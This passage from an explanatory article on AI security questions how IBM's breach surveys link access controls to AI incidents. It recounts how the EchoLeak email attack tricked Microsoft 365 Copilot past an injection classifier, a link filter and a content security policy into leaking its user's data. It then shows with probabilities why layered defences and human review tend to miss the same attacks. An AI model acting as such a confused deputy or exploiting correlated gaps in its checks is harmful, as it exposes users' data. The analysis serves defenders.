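| 20% | 8% | 24% |
| 10% | 17% | 21% |
| 8% | 21% | 21% |

If only 8% of the whole sample had proper controls, organisations with and without them had AI incidents equally often. IBM could settle this by publishing the share of the whole sample with proper controls. For 2025, IBM reported that 97% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls, but did not report the share among the other organisations. It nevertheless wrote in its summary that ungoverned AI systems "are more likely to be breached". If 97% of all organisations lacked proper controls, the finding would show no difference in risk.

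People may also judge whether access controls were "proper" in hindsight. Someone who has just explained how an attacker got into the company's AI system is unlikely to call its controls proper, while a manager at a company that escaped attack has had less reason to look for faults in the same controls. This bias could produce part of the gap. To avoid it, researchers would have to record each company's controls before any breach, using fixed criteria.

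A deeper problem is that every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach. The 32% and 4% are therefore the shares of breached companies that had an AI incident, not the chances that any given company will have one. The two shares can differ even when those chances are the same, as an invented population of 20,000 companies, none with more than one breach, shows.

| | Without controls | With controls |
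|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI breaches | 200 | 200 |
| Other breaches | 400 | 800 |
| AI share of all breaches | 33% | 20% |

In this example, 2% of companies have an AI breach whether or not they have access controls, so the controls make no difference. But the companies with controls are larger and suffer more breaches of other kinds. In a study of breached companies, AI breaches would therefore make up a smaller share of their breaches, which could make the controls look effective. Such a study can also miss a real benefit. If controls halved both AI breaches and other breaches, the AI share would remain 33%, and the study would show no benefit.

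IBM's sample also leaves out very small and very large breaches. The 2026 study covered breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management. A breach that exposed the records of all 50,000 customers of the company using the email assistant would fall within that range. If the company had limited each employee's assistant to 400 customers, a breach through a single misled assistant could be too small to include. Limits on access are meant to make breaches smaller, so the study can miss the cases in which they worked best.

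A company that sets up role-based access for its AI probably also patches its servers, trains its staff and buys from better suppliers, and it may have avoided an AI breach for any of those reasons. Companies that barely use AI bias the comparison the other way. They have little reason to set up AI access controls and little AI to breach, so they would make organisations without controls look safer than they are.

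Emerging Europe notes that all of these figures come from a non-statistical sample, in which respondents describe their own organisations' failures, and that the study doesn't establish causation. The researchers also believe the sample over-represents companies with mature security programmes, it reports. The 4% represents about ten organisations, so a few different answers would change it considerably.

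Access controls are still worth having, since there are good technical reasons to expect them to work, and IBM's data on causes fit this expectation. IBM (2026) reports that the most common types of AI incident in 2026 were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), Limor Kessem concludes that many AI breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than flaws in a particular model. Better access control would plausibly help with many of these breaches, but the study can't show how much.

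It would also help only with AI that the company knows about. Emerging Europe reports that 43% of the organisations had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier and about twice the 21% incident figure.

### EchoLeak

Statistics on breaches rarely show which safeguards an attack got past. Researchers documented EchoLeak in more detail. According to the *EchoLeak* case study, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot defeated several layers of protection:

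- a classifier meant to detect malicious instructions in incoming content
- a filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers
- a content security policy, which restricts the addresses from which a web page may load material

According to Fortune, built-in protections are supposed to ensure that only users can access their own files. They didn't help because Copilot acted as a confused deputy, meaning that it was tricked into misusing its user's access.

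Researchers found EchoLeak, which had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited it in the wild, though outsiders can't easily check this. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft took nearly five months to resolve it. Microsoft first tried and failed to block the attack's routes through the affected applications. It reportedly had a fix ready in April, then delayed it after its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May.

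The EchoLeak case shows that one email could get past all of Copilot's defences, and that a list of safeguards can make a product look better protected than it is. A single case can't show how often those defences failed or how many cruder attacks they stopped. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack as an extended variant of one that researchers had already seen in a dozen products, so Microsoft's defences failed against a new form of a familiar attack. Outside research was the safeguard that worked, since Aim found and reported the flaw before anyone is known to have used it.

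### When layers fail together

Microsoft responded to EchoLeak by adding more layers of defence. This approach, called layered defence or defence in depth, uses several safeguards in a row so that an attack which gets past one meets another. The layers give less protection if they miss the same attacks.

Suppose the email assistant has three layers, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

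0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three miss exactly the same attacks, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. In general, the share is

P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × P(*M*₃ | *M*₁ and *M*₂)

where *M*₁ means that the first layer misses the attack, and P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) is the probability that the second layer misses an attack that the first has already missed. A vendor's brochure typically gives the miss rate for all attacks. For a second layer, the company needs the miss rate for the attacks that reach it.

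| How often later layers miss what earlier ones missed | Share that gets through | Out of 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.1% | 10 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| 100% (same attacks) | 10% | 1,000 |

Layers can fail together even if they have nothing technical in common, because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks on average, and 5% of attacks come from people who have studied the defences. If each layer misses 80% of those attacks and about 6.3% of the rest, about 2.6% of all attacks get past all three. That is 26 times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently, and 99% of the successful attacks come from the skilled group. An attacker who adapts to each layer in turn, as in EchoLeak, makes the independence calculation even less reliable, because the miss rate for ordinary attacks no longer applies.

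Similar layers of protection are more likely to fail together. Two classifiers trained on the same collection of attacks will probably miss the same ones. Uber uses one model to check both the request and the answer, so wording that misleads the first check may well mislead the second. Layers can also share an assumption, for example that anything from the company's own web addresses is safe.

Anthropic's study of permission requests is one of the few to measure this effect. Human testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated approver caught, but only 5% of those it missed. People and software seem to have found the same commands hard to judge, so human review was least effective on the commands where the company would have needed it as a backup.

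Layers that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. An attacker may find a phrase that gets an email past a mail filter, but the phrase won't help against a database that releases only one customer's file, whatever the email says. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". Even these two layers can fail together if one administrator account controls both the filter and the database permissions, because a thief who steals its password can switch off both.

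Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, thinks the industry relies too much on adding controls. He argues in the same article that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new each time the agent runs, so companies should concentrate on detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. This is a fair objection to adding a fourth filter that resembles the first three. But companies can't correct a failure until they detect it, and the organisations in IBM's study took about six months to notice a breach.

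A company can measure how often its layers miss the same attacks. If the email assistant's testers send 1,000 attacks and 100 get past the filter, they can rerun those 100 against the next layer with the filter switched off. If 10 get through, the second layer is matching its overall miss rate of 10%. If 80 get through, the two layers together give little more protection than the filter alone.
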